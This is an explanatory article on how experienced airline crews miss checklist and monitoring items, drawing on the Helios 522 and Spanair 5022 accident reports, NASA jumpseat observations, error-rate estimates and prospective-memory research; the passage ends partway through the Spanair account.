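# Why skilled operators miss checklist items, and what this means for people who check automated systems

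## What checklists and monitoring are for

Airline pilots use two routines to protect a flight against their own mistakes and faults in the aircraft. A checklist is a short written list that the crew works through at set points in the flight, usually aloud, to confirm that the aircraft is ready for what comes next. In monitoring, each pilot continuously tracks where the aircraft is and where it is heading, the state of its systems, and what the other pilot is doing. Airlines use both routines because skilled people sometimes make mistakes, but the same people have to notice those mistakes. The safety record of airlines in developed countries suggests that this mostly works. But checklists and monitoring sometimes fail, and occasionally they fail together, even with an experienced crew, as they did on a Boeing 737 that crashed near Athens in 2005.

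### Helios Airways flight 522

The flight left Larnaca, Cyprus, for Prague on the morning of 14 August 2005 with 115 passengers and six crew. The Greek Air Accident Investigation and Aviation Safety Board (AAIASB) investigated the crash. Its *Aircraft Accident Report Helios Airways Flight HCY522* (2006) begins a few hours before departure. On the previous flight, the cabin crew had heard bangs from a rear door with a freezing seal. A ground engineer pressurised the cabin on the ground to look for leaks, which required him to turn a selector on the panel above the pilots' heads from AUTO to MAN (manual).

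The selector determines whether cabin pressure is controlled automatically or manually. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Boeing 737-300 Helios Airways Flight 52, HCY522* explains that the engines feed air into the cabin and the air leaves through an outflow valve towards the rear. In AUTO, a controller opens and closes the valve to keep the cabin at a safe pressure as the aircraft climbs. In MAN, the valve stays where someone last set it, which after the leak test was partly open.

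The maintenance manual ended the test with an instruction to return the aircraft to its initial condition, followed by three specific actions that did not include resetting the selector. The engineer later said he had turned it back anyway. AAIASB concluded that he had not, because a memory chip in the pressure controller had recorded manual mode during the flight and the pilots would have had no reason to choose it.

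Then the pilots came aboard. A crew sets up the cockpit with flows, which are sequences of switch actions that a pilot does from memory, panel by panel, in a fixed order. On the ground, the pressurisation panel was the first officer's job. His preflight flow would have had between 40 and 80 actions. Eight of them concerned this panel, and the last was to make sure the mode selector was in AUTO. The selector stayed in MAN, even though a green light reading MANUAL was lit on the panel, probably at full brightness because the sun had been up for more than two hours.

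A flow is the first half of a procedure called flow-then-check. In the second half, the crew reads a normal checklist, the kind used on every flight, to confirm the most important items from the flow. Most of these checklists work by challenge and response. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), a NASA study for which Berman watched crews on 60 airline flights, illustrates this with the landing gear. One pilot reads out "landing gear". The other looks, sees that the gear is down and that three green lights are on, one for each gear locked in place, and answers "down, three green". The first pilot then looks too. This is a good checklist item, partly because the answer describes what the pilot should see.

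The corresponding item on the Helios crew's Before Start checklist was worse. Item 12 of 25 combined air conditioning with pressurisation, and its response had three parts: the air-conditioning packs, the air supply from the engines, and the word "set". "Set" stood for all eight actions on the pressurisation panel. Many pilots told the investigators informally that they said it after checking only the two altitudes dialled into the panel. Whatever the crew of flight 522 did when they reached the item, the selector was still in MAN when they left the gate.

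In the air, the pilot flying controls the flight path, while the pilot monitoring watches it, supports the first pilot and, on this aircraft, takes over the pressurisation panel. Procedures turn some of this monitoring into callouts, which a pilot must say aloud at a set point. The most common example is "one thousand to go", which the pilot monitoring says 1,000 feet before the aircraft reaches its assigned altitude. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) explains that the call confirms that both pilots have the same altitude in mind and draws their attention to what the autopilot is about to do. Airlines can script cabin pressure checks in a similar way. After earlier incidents on 737s, Irish investigators asked an airline to add a specific pressurisation check on passing 10,000 feet, and the airline agreed.

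The Helios crew had one more list to read before they got that high, the After Takeoff checklist. The first of its four items was pressurisation again, with "set" as the answer, but the selector stayed in MAN. Crews run this list while raising the gear and flaps, watching the climb and talking to controllers.

About five and a half minutes after takeoff, as the aircraft climbed through 12,040 feet, a horn sounded because the air in the cabin had become as thin as it is at 10,000 feet. The 737 used the same horn on the ground to warn that the crew had not configured the aircraft for takeoff. Pilots know the horn as a takeoff warning, partly because captains test it before departure, and most will never hear it in flight. Within half a minute the crew had disconnected and reconnected the autopilot, then pulled the throttles back and restored them. Pulling the throttles back is the right response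 to a takeoff warning. The captain then radioed the company and, according to the dispatcher, reported a takeoff configuration warning.

The crew had a checklist for the actual problem. An emergency checklist, which manuals also call "non-normal", helps a crew diagnose and handle a fault. It usually works as read-do, with no flow beforehand: a pilot reads an item, someone carries it out, and only then does the crew go on to the next. The steps for this horn were to put on oxygen masks, establish communication with each other, turn the mode selector to MAN and close the outflow valve. The selector was already in MAN, and the next step would have shut the valve through which they were losing air. There is no evidence that the pilots began this checklist. They had no reason to open it because they had mistaken the horn for a different warning.

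At about 17,000 feet, an amber caution light came on. Two events that happened at nearly the same time could have triggered it. The thin air set off the warning for the equipment cooling fans, and the oxygen masks dropped in the passenger cabin. The crew left the light on for 53 seconds, so whichever event came second could not trigger it again. The captain focused on the cooling fans. The ground engineer said he asked the captain to confirm that the pressurisation panel was in AUTO, and that the captain replied by asking where the circuit breakers for the cooling equipment were.

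The last transmission came 13 minutes after takeoff, at 28,900 feet. Both pilots then lost consciousness from lack of oxygen. The autopilot levelled the aircraft at 34,000 feet, flew the programmed route to Athens and entered a holding pattern. Near the end a cabin attendant with a commercial pilot's licence got into the cockpit and tried to take control, but the fuel was running out. The aircraft hit a hillside nearly three hours after takeoff, and all 121 people on board died.

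### Layers of defence

There were six main chances to stop this: the preflight flow, two checklists, a horn, a caution light and a direct question over the radio. Airlines build in this redundancy, known as layered defences, because every safeguard lets some errors through. Each layer can catch what the earlier ones missed, and an accident happens only when an error gets past them all. Dismukes and Berman think this works fairly well, since most deviations from procedure have no consequences. But a weak layer is hard to notice. If the flow fails and the checklist catches the error, or if both fail on a day when the switch was already in the right place, the aircraft lands normally and nobody has much reason to investigate.

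Layers also protect less when they share a weakness. The same two people did the flow and both checklists, within perhaps an hour, expecting the selector to be where it always was, and both lists worded the item in the same vague way. Whatever led the crew to miss the selector the first time was probably still affecting them the second and third times. The horn didn't share this weakness, because it responded to the actual pressure in the cabin, whatever the pilots believed about their switches. It worked, but the crew misunderstood it.

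Other crews had been through much of the same sequence and survived because a later safeguard worked. In one case that NASA's incident reporting office circulated in December 2004, a 737 crew mistook the cabin altitude horn for a takeoff warning and tried to solve the wrong problem until the first officer happened to remember the horn's other meaning. Boeing reviewed 737 pressurisation incidents of all causes between 1998 and 2004 and found 74 in which the cabin altitude horn had sounded. The passenger masks had also dropped in 29 of those.

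The fixes that followed the accident suggest which layers were easy to strengthen. In 2006 the FAA ordered clearer written procedures for setting up the system and interpreting the horn. Crews kept misreading the horn, so in 2008 the agency added a compulsory briefing before the first flight of the day. It ordered separate warning lights for the older 737s in 2011 and for some of the later ones in 2013. Changing the checklists was not straightforward either. Two months before the crash, Boeing had issued a revised After Takeoff checklist, which Helios had not adopted. The revision replaced the vague pressurisation item with two precise ones, about the engine air supply and the air-conditioning packs. Neither mentioned the mode selector, which AAIASB argued the checklists should have included.

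### Slips, lapses and violations

Calling what the crew did a repeated error is imprecise, because "error" covers several different things. The broadest term is deviation, which means any departure from the written procedure, whatever the reason. Some deviations are sensible. A pilot who holds back the "one thousand to go" call because a controller is speaking has probably done the right thing.

A slip is a correct intention badly carried out. On one of the flights that Berman and Dismukes describe, a first officer transposed the digits of a heading that air traffic control had assigned. In a memory lapse, a person forgets an intention before it is time to act on it. Another first officer should have called for a checklist at 18,000 feet and apparently did not think of it until 10,000. In a violation, the pilot knows what the procedure requires and deliberately does something else, such as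 reciting a checklist from memory when the airline requires crews to read the card.

An observer in the cockpit will find it hard to tell why a pilot omitted an item. If the "one thousand to go" call never comes, the pilot may have forgotten it, may have been looking elsewhere and not known the altitude, may have decided that the radio mattered more, or may have stopped bothering with the call. Dismukes and Berman did not try to sort accidental deviations from intentional ones, because in most instances they "could not infer intent with confidence". It was difficult even to tell whether a pilot had looked at a switch. Berman judged this by the direction of the pilot's head, but the pilot's eyes could have been on something else. Intent is also unclear when a pilot recites a list from memory, since someone who has read the same card for years may start doing so without deciding to.

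Accident investigators usually have less evidence than an observer in the cockpit. The voice recorder on flight 522 kept only the last 30 minutes, so it did not preserve the preflight conversation. The first officer may have lost his place in the flow and never reached the selector, or he may have looked straight at it and perceived AUTO, a failure known as looking without seeing. The pilots may have answered "set" out of habit without looking up, or may not have read the list aloud at all. Each of these leaves the same evidence, a selector in the wrong position, although the remedies differ. Stricter discipline might help with a skipped list, but it would do little for a pilot who looked at the selector and saw the wrong setting.

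A weak crew does not seem enough to explain the omissions, although AAIASB went some way towards that view. The first officer's training records contained five years of remarks about his use of checklists and procedures. Five months before the accident, an examiner had written, "Do not rush through check lists." The investigators concluded that these remarks explained the omissions. But the captain, who had 5,500 hours in command of 737s, was there too, and a challenge-and-response list is supposed to involve both pilots.

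Something very similar happened to another crew while an observer sat behind them. One of the airlines that Berman and Dismukes studied flew a mixed fleet of 737s, and on a few of the aircraft the first officer had to switch the pressurisation system to flight mode during the flow after engine start. On one flight the first officer missed this step, perhaps following the routine for the more common type. The pilots then went through two checklists covering the settings on that panel and did not notice the mistake.

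The pilots had set up such panels on flight after flight for years, yet they left out a familiar action and then missed the omission on the checklists meant to reveal it. AAIASB suspected that all that practice contributed to the errors. A pilot who has done a flow often enough no longer has to think about it, and one who has nearly always found the selector in AUTO expects to find it there again. A few minutes later, the pilot who looks up at the panel for the checklist still expects to see AUTO and also remembers having just checked it.

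## Running a normal checklist

Investigators had to use a memory chip and the position of a selector to work out what the Helios crew had missed. The same lapses usually do no harm on ordinary flights, so hardly anyone hears of them. Dismukes and Berman looked for them on such flights. As far as they knew, nobody had published a direct observational study of checklist use on airline flights since 1993.

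### Sixty flights from the jumpseat

Berman, an airline pilot, made all the observations from the jumpseat, a spare seat in the cockpit. Security rules had kept most researchers out of cockpits since September 2001, but he was already an experienced observer for Line Operations Safety Audits, in which observers ride along on normal flights and note how crews handle errors. Of the 60 flights, 39 were part of such an audit. Two flights were with one large US airline, and the rest were with another US carrier and a foreign one. The flights covered six aircraft types, and almost half were on Boeing 737s.

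Before each flight, Berman studied the airline's manual for the aircraft, so he knew what the crew should do and in what order. He took notes on a small pad and wrote them up as a narrative straight after the flight. He tried to record every departure from the manual that he could see, including trivial ones and ones that circumstances had forced on the crew.

He counted 899 deviations, an average of 15.0 per flight, with a range of one to 38. Of these, 194 involved checklist use and 391 involved monitoring. The other 314 involved what the study calls primary procedures, which are flying, navigating, communicating, planning and setting up systems. In an audit of 314 flights published in 1999, Klinect, Wilhelm and Helmreich found an average of only 1.84 errors per flight. Dismukes and Berman think their figure is higher mainly because they deliberately counted minor departures and concentrated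 on details that most audits leave out for lack of time. The average of 15.0 therefore measures how closely crews followed the manual, and most of the deviations were not dangerous.

The method has some serious weaknesses. Only one observer could go on each flight, so there is no way to know whether a second observer would have recorded the same things. Berman noticed more checklist deviations in the aircraft he knew best, and he was busiest taking notes when the crews were busiest. It was hard for him to judge from the jumpseat where the pilots were looking or what they intended, and the researchers did not get to ask the crews about what he had seen. The crews also knew he was watching, which probably made them more careful than usual. Dismukes and Berman advise caution in comparing how often each type of deviation occurred, and they do not compare airlines.

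The checklist deviations were spread unevenly across flights. The mean was 3.2 per flight, but about a third of the flights had none. Berman recorded two or fewer on 31 flights and between three and 13 on the other 29. Crews that made more checklist deviations before takeoff also tended to make more afterwards, with a correlation of 0.54. This suggests that some crews are consistently less strict than others, though part of the correlation could come from Berman himself, since he would have noticed more deviations both before and after takeoff on an aircraft he knew well.

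Inexperience does not seem to explain the difference. Pilots in their first year in their seat and aircraft type made about as many deviations overall as everyone else, although the airlines in the study hired only experienced pilots. Crews on late flights did no worse than crews on time.

Dismukes and Berman sorted the 194 checklist deviations into six types after the observations were over, by what the pilots had done. In the order in which a crew would meet them, they are:

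| Step | What went wrong | Deviations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling for the list | Pilot did not call for it | 13 | 7% |
| Calling for the list | Crew started it at a bad time | 31 | 16% |
| Doing the flow first | Crew skipped the flow, or part of it, and used the list as read-do | 48 | 25% |
| Reading | Pilot recited the list from memory | 17 | 9% |
| Looking | Pilot answered without looking, or without taking in what was there | 43 | 22% |
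| Answering and finishing | Crew left out an item, or did it incompletely or wrongly | 42 | 22% |

### Calling for the list

A checklist normally begins when one pilot, usually the pilot flying, calls for it by name. This takes prospective memory, which means remembering to do something later, at the right moment. Most of the aircraft in the study had nothing to prompt a pilot who forgot. Pilots failed to call for a checklist 13 times, and in ten of those cases the other pilot suggested it. Dismukes and Berman think these were almost certainly memory failures, caused by distractions or by having to do things out of the usual order.

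AIN's *Flap Setting Error, Checklist Failure Led to Hawker 900XP Excursion at Telluride* (2026) describes a July 2024 accident in Colorado in which nobody ran the checklist. Two pilots were taking an empty business jet home from a mountain airport more than 9,000 feet above sea level, where the thin air lengthens the takeoff run. The flight manual required them to set the flaps before takeoff and to check them again when they lined up on the runway. Flaps extend from the wings to give more lift at low speed. The runway was 7,111 feet long, and the aircraft would have needed roughly 6,400 to 7,000 feet with the flaps at 15 degrees, but it needed at least 7,900 feet with them up.

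The jet's flaps were up during the attempted takeoff. Halfway down the runway, it had not reached three-quarters of its planned speed, and the pilot flying abandoned the takeoff. The aircraft ran through the crushable surface at the end of the runway and stopped partly in a field. Nobody was hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the pilots had not discussed checklists or the aircraft's configuration between start-up and the attempted takeoff. It named the failure to configure the aircraft properly as the probable cause and the failure to use checklists as a contributing factor. The crew had also accepted a tailwind above the aircraft's limit.

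A crew might also skip a list because it has stopped using lists. AIN compares Telluride with a 2014 crash in Massachusetts, in which a Gulfstream crew tried to take off with the gust lock on. The lock holds the control surfaces still while an aircraft is parked. Seven people died, and the NTSB cited "habitual noncompliance with checklists" as a contributing factor. A reminder might help a crew that forgets a list, but it would do little for one that has stopped using them. Failing to call for a list was the least common of the six kinds of failure among the airline crews Berman watched.

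Crews ran a checklist at the wrong moment 31 times. One captain called for the Taxi checklist as the aircraft approached a runway intersection, so the first officer looked down at the card when both pilots should have been watching for other aircraft. In other cases the pilot monitoring started a checklist before anyone had called for it. Dismukes and Berman attribute these cases mostly to poor management of competing tasks, and note that pilots typically get little detailed training in when to start a checklist if several things need doing at once.

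### Skipping the flow and reciting the list

In the most common failure, the crew ran the checklist without first completing the flow. At all three airlines, most normal checklists were the second half of a flow-then-check procedure. In 48 cases, one or both pilots skipped some or all of the flow and then set the items one by one as they read them out, using the checklist as a read-do list, like the ones crews use in emergencies.

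A crew that skips the flow and goes straight to the checklist checks each item once instead of twice, and doesn't check anything that appears only in the flow. This can look orderly from the jumpseat, because the crew still reads every item and sets every switch on the list. At one airline, the flow for the In-range checklist, which crews do during descent, included turning on the seat belt sign, checking the pressurisation and scanning the flight instruments for warning flags. The checklist repeated the first two items but left out the instrument scan, so a pilot who went straight to the list never did the scan.

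Crews did this list as read-do most of the time. That may partly explain why Berman recorded 33 checklist deviations in descent, more than in any other phase except the preparations before taxi. When most crews depart from a procedure in the same way, the procedure may be at fault. Dismukes and Berman suspect this one did not suit the conditions in which crews had to use it. Another checklist duplicated almost everything in its flow, and the pilots may have found it easier to do the work once.

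Berman and Dismukes think there is a more general reluctance behind this. Many people find it hard to make themselves check something carefully twice within a few minutes. The second check feels like a waste of time because it almost never turns anything up. A pilot in a hurry can merge the two, which saves some effort every time and does harm only when the first check would have gone wrong.

The pilot monitoring recited the list from memory seventeen times instead of reading it from the card. This violation is unsurprising, since reading each line of a familiar list is slower and takes more effort than reciting it. But the card is there so that pilots don't have to rely on memory. If a pilot leaves out an item while reciting, nothing in front of either pilot shows that it was missed.

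### Looking, answering and finishing

Dismukes and Berman recorded 43 cases in which a pilot answered a challenge without properly checking the item. Their category covers pilots who did not look, answered before they looked, or gave the standard answer when the item was in the wrong state. On one flight the first officer read out "Doors?" and the captain answered "Closed" while looking down at his flight bag. The rear cargo door was open, and the overhead panel showed it.

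The first officer caught that mistake, which is what the cross-check is for. But the pilot reading the checklist has to look from the card to the panel and back for every line, which takes time. Berman saw one first officer who did not look up from the card to verify the overhead items, so those items got no second check.

Pilots can read a checklist aloud without one responding to the other, and speaking an item does not by itself make anyone check it. In 2021, a Cessna business jet crashed at Farmington, Connecticut, killing four people. The voice recording includes the pilots speaking items from the before-takeoff list. But there was no challenge and response on that list or on the lists immediately before and after it, according to NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, and neither pilot mentioned releasing the parking brake.

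In another 42 cases the crew left out an item, or answered it incompletely or in the wrong words. A pilot might say "set" where the airline required a number, so the answer didn't prove that anyone had read the instrument. These errors were especially likely on items that covered two things. One hydraulics item required the pilot to look at the pump switches overhead and the pressure gauges on the panel in front, and some pilots checked only the switches before giving an answer that covered both. Berman and Dismukes suspect that many of them didn't realize they had left anything out.

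Some omissions followed an interruption, but in many cases Berman saw nothing that could have disturbed the crew. The category also includes lists that nobody declared complete. Without that declaration, a list that stopped two items early sounds much like one that the crew finished.

### Why practised pilots give wrong answers

Dismukes and Berman offer several explanations for wrong answers, all drawn from existing research on attention and memory. They call these explanations "somewhat speculative, but arguably plausible", and that caution applies to everything they say about causes, because their study could show that a captain said "closed" when a door was open but not why he said it.

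One explanation is that practice makes the answer automatic, as it does the flow. Hearing "doors" may be enough to prompt "closed", just as "how are you?" prompts "fine". The pilot may not realise he has not looked. This would explain why the captain with his head in his flight bag gave the right answer for a door in its usual position.

When a first officer asked about the "APU bleed", a valve that supplies compressed air from a small auxiliary engine, another captain appeared to look at the switch as he answered "On", but it was off. Dismukes and Berman suggest that he looked without seeing, and perceived the setting he expected. A hurried glance would make this error more likely because it gives the pilot less chance to notice anything unexpected.

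A pilot may also answer a checklist item from his memory of an earlier flight. He has set the same switch on hundreds of flights, perhaps most recently a few hours ago, and the memories are hard to tell apart. He may clearly remember turning the switch on, but from this morning's flight. Psychologists call it source memory confusion when someone remembers a real event but is wrong about which occasion it belongs to. Pilots who answer from memory instead of looking again are particularly at risk, and written procedures are often vague about whether they must look again at something they set during the flow. Some items can only be answered from memory, such as whether the ground crew has signalled that its equipment is clear of the aircraft.

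Eye tracking could help separate these explanations. A pilot who answers automatically, or from a memory of another flight, may not look at the switch, whereas a pilot who looks without seeing must point his eyes at it. Dismukes and Berman had no eye-tracking data of their own, but they propose recording pilots' gaze during training, and state that a fixation shorter than 300 milliseconds is too brief to process the information adequately. By that standard, a tracker could show that a pilot had not looked or had looked too briefly. A long fixation followed by a wrong answer would be much better evidence of looking without seeing than the angle of a captain's head. They also cite a 2007 simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens that combined eye tracking with observations of experienced pilots' behaviour. That study was about how pilots monitor the autopilot's displays, so it supports the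 explanation for checklists only by analogy.

Whatever the cause, pilots have little chance to discover that their checking has got worse. A bad landing is obvious to the pilot who made it, but a skipped look usually has no effect, so the habit of looking can weaken for years without any sign of trouble. Airlines may add to the problem by telling pilots to be slow and deliberate with their checklists while pressing them to leave on time.

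Berman and Dismukes warn airlines not to blame the deviations on laziness, and they think most were unwitting. They cannot confirm this from their data, because Berman could rarely judge intent. Klinect and colleagues had reported that intentional noncompliance made up 54 per cent of the errors in their audit, the largest category. The two views may conflict less than they seem to, because a pilot can choose a shortcut at first and later take it without thinking. But reciting a list from memory is at least partly a choice, and it seems unlikely that all 48 of the crews' shortened flows were accidental.

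Telling pilots to try harder would not help them notice that they had skipped a check they believe they made. One first officer had a better technique, which was to point at each item on the overhead panel as he called it out. This drew both pilots' attention to the switch and slowed the checklist a little. Pointing should make automatic replies less likely, because the pilot has to find the switch before speaking. Berman and Dismukes recommend the technique, but they did not measure whether pilots who point make fewer mistakes.

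### How low the error rate is

Measured against the number of chances to go wrong, 3.2 checklist deviations per flight is not many. One airline in the study used ten checklists per flight on one of its aircraft types, with 197 challenges and responses in total. A pilot can get each of these wrong in several ways, such as not answering, using the wrong words or not looking. If one assumes three ways for each, there are 591 opportunities on a flight, and the rate is

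3.2 ÷ (197 × 3) ≈ 0.0054, or about 0.5 per cent.

Dismukes and Berman do not say how many ways there were to make an error, but they too conclude that the error rate was probably well under one per cent, which is typical of many kinds of skilled work.

The result depends heavily on what counts as an opportunity for error. The 197 entries consist of 80 challenges and 117 responses, so the calculation counts the two sides of the same item separately. Counting only the challenges, again with three ways to go wrong on each, raises the rate to about 1.3 per cent. The number of deviations is uncertain as well. When a pilot recited a whole list from memory, Berman recorded one deviation, although the pilot had gone through every item without the card. Half a per cent is a reasonable order of magnitude, but the true rate is probably higher.

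Even at this low rate, an airline with 1,000 flights a day would have about 3,200 checklist deviations a day if its crews performed like those in the study. Nearly all of them would be harmless because the switch the pilot failed to check would already be in the right position. The dangerous cases are the few flights where the switch is in the wrong position and the check also fails.

Suppose crews leave a particular switch in the wrong position on one flight in 1,000, and the checklist fails to reveal it one time in 200, the half per cent above. If the two failures are independent, both happen on one flight in 200,000, or about once every 200 days at the airline. But they are unlikely to be independent, since the same pilots do both the flow and the checklist, as they did on flight 522. If the checklist fails one time in ten when the switch is wrong, both failures would happen together once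 every ten days.

These inputs are invented, but they show why the overall error rate can be misleading. Berman measured how often pilots departed from the checklist procedure, mostly while they were checking switches that were already correct. To judge how much protection a checklist gives, we would need to know how often it fails when something is wrong. The study gives only a rough indication of this. Berman recorded 62 errors in setting up aircraft systems, and nobody corrected about half of them. Only some of those settings were on a checklist, but the crew had missed these on both the flow and the list. This suggests that the failure rate is far above half a per cent when the check is needed.

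### The Philadelphia Learjet

A wrong setting found in the wreckage does not by itself show that a checklist failure caused the crash. On 31 January 2025 a Learjet 55 air ambulance took off from Northeast Philadelphia Airport, climbed into low cloud, and dived into the city about a minute later. The crash killed all six people on board and two on the ground. In August 2026 the NTSB released the evidence it had gathered, including a measurement of the pitch trim, a tail adjustment that helps hold the nose at the angle the pilot wants.

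Investigators concluded that the trim was at 3.97 immediately before the impact, according to AIN's *NTSB Releases Docket Info on Philadelphia Learjet Medevac Accident* (2026). The scale runs from 1, fully nose-down, to 11, fully nose-up. Checklists from the wreckage gave a setting of 5.6 for the way the operator said it had loaded the aircraft, so the crew had written guidance, and the aircraft was trimmed more nose-down than that guidance required. The trim was only just outside the indicator's green band for takeoff, which ran from 4 to 8. A pilot who glanced at the pointer could easily have thought it was in the green.

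It is less clear how much the setting mattered. Investigators said the pilots would have had to apply up to 50 pounds of force to the controls during takeoff and 12 pounds in level flight (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Arthur Alan Wolk, an aviation lawyer and pilot, told the paper that he doubted the trim explanation. NTSB also raised the possibility of an illusion that can affect pilots when they cannot see the horizon. The inner ear cannot distinguish forward acceleration from a backward tilt, so an accelerating aircraft can feel as if its nose is higher than it is, and a pilot who trusts the feeling may push the nose down. NTSB calculated that the apparent angle of the nose was higher than the real angle for the whole flight, and kept rising as the real angle fell below the horizon.

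Investigators were still trying to determine the cause when the documents came out, according to PhillyVoice's *3 findings from NTSB investigation into the Northeast Philly medical jet crash* (2026). Godlewski's *NTSB Releases New Details on Fatal Philadelphia Learjet Crash* reports that the cockpit voice recorder was not working, so investigators lack the evidence that would show what happened to the checklist. The pilots may have skipped the trim item, answered it without looking, or set the trim correctly and changed it after takeoff.

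## Picking up a checklist after an interruption

Berman's crews started some checklists normally but did not finish them. One crew called for the Approach checklist early, put off the last two items and later forgot them. Another crew never completed the last item on its checklist after something interrupted the departure briefing. Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, give both as examples of recurring patterns. The pilots knew what the items required but did not remember them in time.

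Returning to an interrupted checklist takes prospective memory, as calling for one does. The pilot has turned to something else, and often nobody prompts him to go back. Practice gives only limited protection. A pilot who has lowered the landing gear thousands of times may still forget to lower it, even though he is very unlikely to forget how.

A cue usually brings an intention back to mind. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes (2003), in *Human Memory and Cockpit Operations*, explain that a good cue is strongly linked to the intended action and hard to miss when the action is due. A warning voice that calls "Gear, Gear" to a pilot who has forgotten to lower the landing gear meets both conditions. Most cockpit cues are weaker, but they are enough in a familiar routine because finishing each step of a flow reminds the pilot of the next. If a controller calls in the middle of the flow, or one step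 has to wait, the pilot loses that reminder.

### Seventy-five memory failures

Nowinski and colleagues looked for forgotten tasks in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary accounts of incidents. They read 1,299 reports, a random fifth of those on US airline operations from 2001, and found memory errors in 105. Mechanics or controllers made 30 of these errors and pilots made the other 75, so about 6 per cent of the sample described a pilot's memory failure.

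Only one of the 75 cases involved remembering the wrong information, when a crew recalled another crew's clearance instead of their own. In the other 74, a pilot failed to do something at the right time. Two of the researchers discussed these reports and sorted them by what seemed to have influenced the pilot most.

In the largest group, with 27 reports, crews lacked an adequate cue. Thirteen of the 74 reports came from crews that had landed without clearance, and 12 of those crews had forgotten to change radio frequency and call the tower. An approach controller normally tells a crew to switch to the tower immediately, but some of these crews had been told to switch later, at a particular point on the approach. When they reached that point, they were busy and nobody reminded them. On previous flights they had nearly always received clearance by then, so its absence was easy to overlook.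 Most noticed the mistake after landing, when they went to change to the ground controller's frequency and found the radio still set to approach.

In 19 reports, the pilot was absorbed in another task when he should have been monitoring for the right moment to act. One crew lost some of their autopilot guidance shortly after takeoff, and the captain asked the first officer to change a switch. While the first officer was looking for it, the aircraft climbed through its assigned altitude.

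Another 14 reports described habit capture, in which a person means to do something unusual but does the usual thing instead. One crew accepted a change of route but continued along the original airway, which they flew three or four times a week. Nowinski and colleagues suspect that the pilots could have stated the new route correctly if asked, but their surroundings cued the old one.

In the remaining 14 reports, the pilot probably never formed a clear intention. One crew was taxiing to runway 28 when a controller closed it and sent them to runway 24R. They took off with the heading selector still set for runway 28. Changing runways requires several adjustments, and a pilot can intend to "set up for the new runway" without thinking of each one. Crews normally set the heading during their preflight flow, which this crew had finished before the runway changed.

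The researchers acknowledge that the categories overlap. The crew that changed runways had also lost their usual cue, so another reader might have put their report in a different category. The researchers sorted the reports by discussion, so the study doesn't measure how often two people sorting separately would have agreed. The reports also contain only what pilots chose to write afterwards about their own lapses.

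Voluntary reports cannot show how often pilots forget things. The 6 per cent is a share of reports, and nobody knows how many flights there were or how many lapses went unreported. Pilots can report only the lapses they discover, and they are more likely to discover one that a controller points out, such as a wrong altitude, than a skipped item that made no difference. Many reports also contained too little detail to judge whether memory was involved. Nowinski and colleagues therefore thought that the count of 105 was probably a substantial underestimate.

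Accident records cover far fewer events, but investigators study each one much more thoroughly. Dismukes and Berman count 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a task that was critical to the flight and did not catch the omission with the checklist.

### Taxiing by the manual and in practice

The situations that lead to forgetting are common on ordinary flights. Loukopoulos, Dismukes and Barshi studied them for their book *The Multitasking Myth* (2009). *Prospective Memory, Concurrent Task Management, and Pilot Error* (2007) describes the fieldwork, which focused on the Boeing 737. The researchers read the procedures, took part in classroom and simulator training at two major airlines, and watched many flights from the jumpseat.

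They compared what they saw with the airlines' manuals. According to Dismukes and Berman, the manuals presented the work as a predictable sequence of tasks under the crew's control. On real flights, crews dealt with interruptions, simultaneous demands, tasks out of their usual order and unexpected new tasks.

While taxiing out, for example, the crew has to finish preparing the aircraft while also following a route across the airport, keeping track of other aircraft and talking to controllers. They have to look at the panels and the checklist to prepare, but they also need to look outside. Dismukes and Berman describe an airline that overhauled its Taxi checklist because of this conflict. Shifting attention between tasks had been a major factor in its rejected takeoffs and in cases where aircraft entered runways without permission.

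Bad weather can change the order of the tasks. Normally, the captain calls for the flaps before the aircraft starts to taxi. If there is ice or snow on the ground, he leaves them up to avoid contaminating them and has to remember to set them later (AeroSafety World, 2009). By the time the aircraft nears the runway, the usual moment for setting them has passed, and on almost every other flight they would already be down. The airline that overhauled its procedures found it could avoid some of this risk by keeping the normal order for aircraft types that don't need their flaps up on contaminated taxiways.

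Interruptions are harder to remove. In *Avoiding Traps* (2021), co-author Barshi, a NASA psychologist, notes that speech causes a large majority of cockpit interruptions. People find speech hard to ignore, and even deciding whether it matters takes their attention away from the list. A pilot who returns to the list may resume a line or two too far down. Barshi adds that source memory confusion (mistaking where a memory comes from) can make pilots feel sure they have already completed an item.

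The jumpseat work shows which situations crews meet, but it doesn't measure how much each one increases the chance of forgetting. That would require counting how often crews handled the same situation without forgetting.

### Spanair flight 5022

On 20 August 2008, an MD-82 was due to fly from Madrid to Gran Canaria with 172 people on board. CIAIAC's *Report A-032/2008* (2011), the official Spanish accident report, describes the aircraft's two attempts to depart. On the first, the crew set the flaps to 11 degrees, taxied to the runway and received clearance to take off. They then reported that the outside air temperature probe was overheating. Its reading had reached 104°C.

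The crew taxied back to a stand. Mechanics confirmed that the probe's heater was drawing power on the ground, then pulled a circuit breaker to disconnect it. The rules allowed the aircraft to fly with the heater disconnected if no icing was forecast. The flight was already late, and the captain remarked on the delay.

Once the crew had shut down the engines, any further departure counted as a new flight, so they had to prepare the cockpit again. CIAIAC concluded that they did not do so because they had already prepared it before the first taxi. The radio was still on the last frequency they had used, so the first officer asked the wrong controller for permission to start the engines.

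The first officer then failed to set the flaps. Spanair pilots told investigators that the first officer normally moved the flap lever when the captain asked, after ground staff had signalled that the area was clear. Colleagues recalled that this captain always asked, but this time the voice recorder picked up no request. The first officer was used to acting on a request, and the operations manual did not say whether he should wait for one. CIAIAC thought this explained why he did not set the flaps, perhaps together with his preoccupation with the automatic throttle, but it could not be certain.

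The After Start checklist should have revealed the mistake almost immediately. Its ninth and last item covered the flaps and the slats, which extend from the front of the wing and also add lift at low speed. The first officer had read eight items when the captain asked him to request permission to taxi, and neither pilot went back to the ninth.

During the taxi, the crew read another checklist. One item concerned a green light for a system that provides extra thrust if an engine fails. The light does not come on unless the slats are in position for takeoff, so a crew that knew about the connection would have had a reason to check them. The crew did not give the takeoff briefing, which was the last item and includes the flap setting. CIAIAC suggests that the captain may have thought it unnecessary because the crew had already held one before the first attempt.

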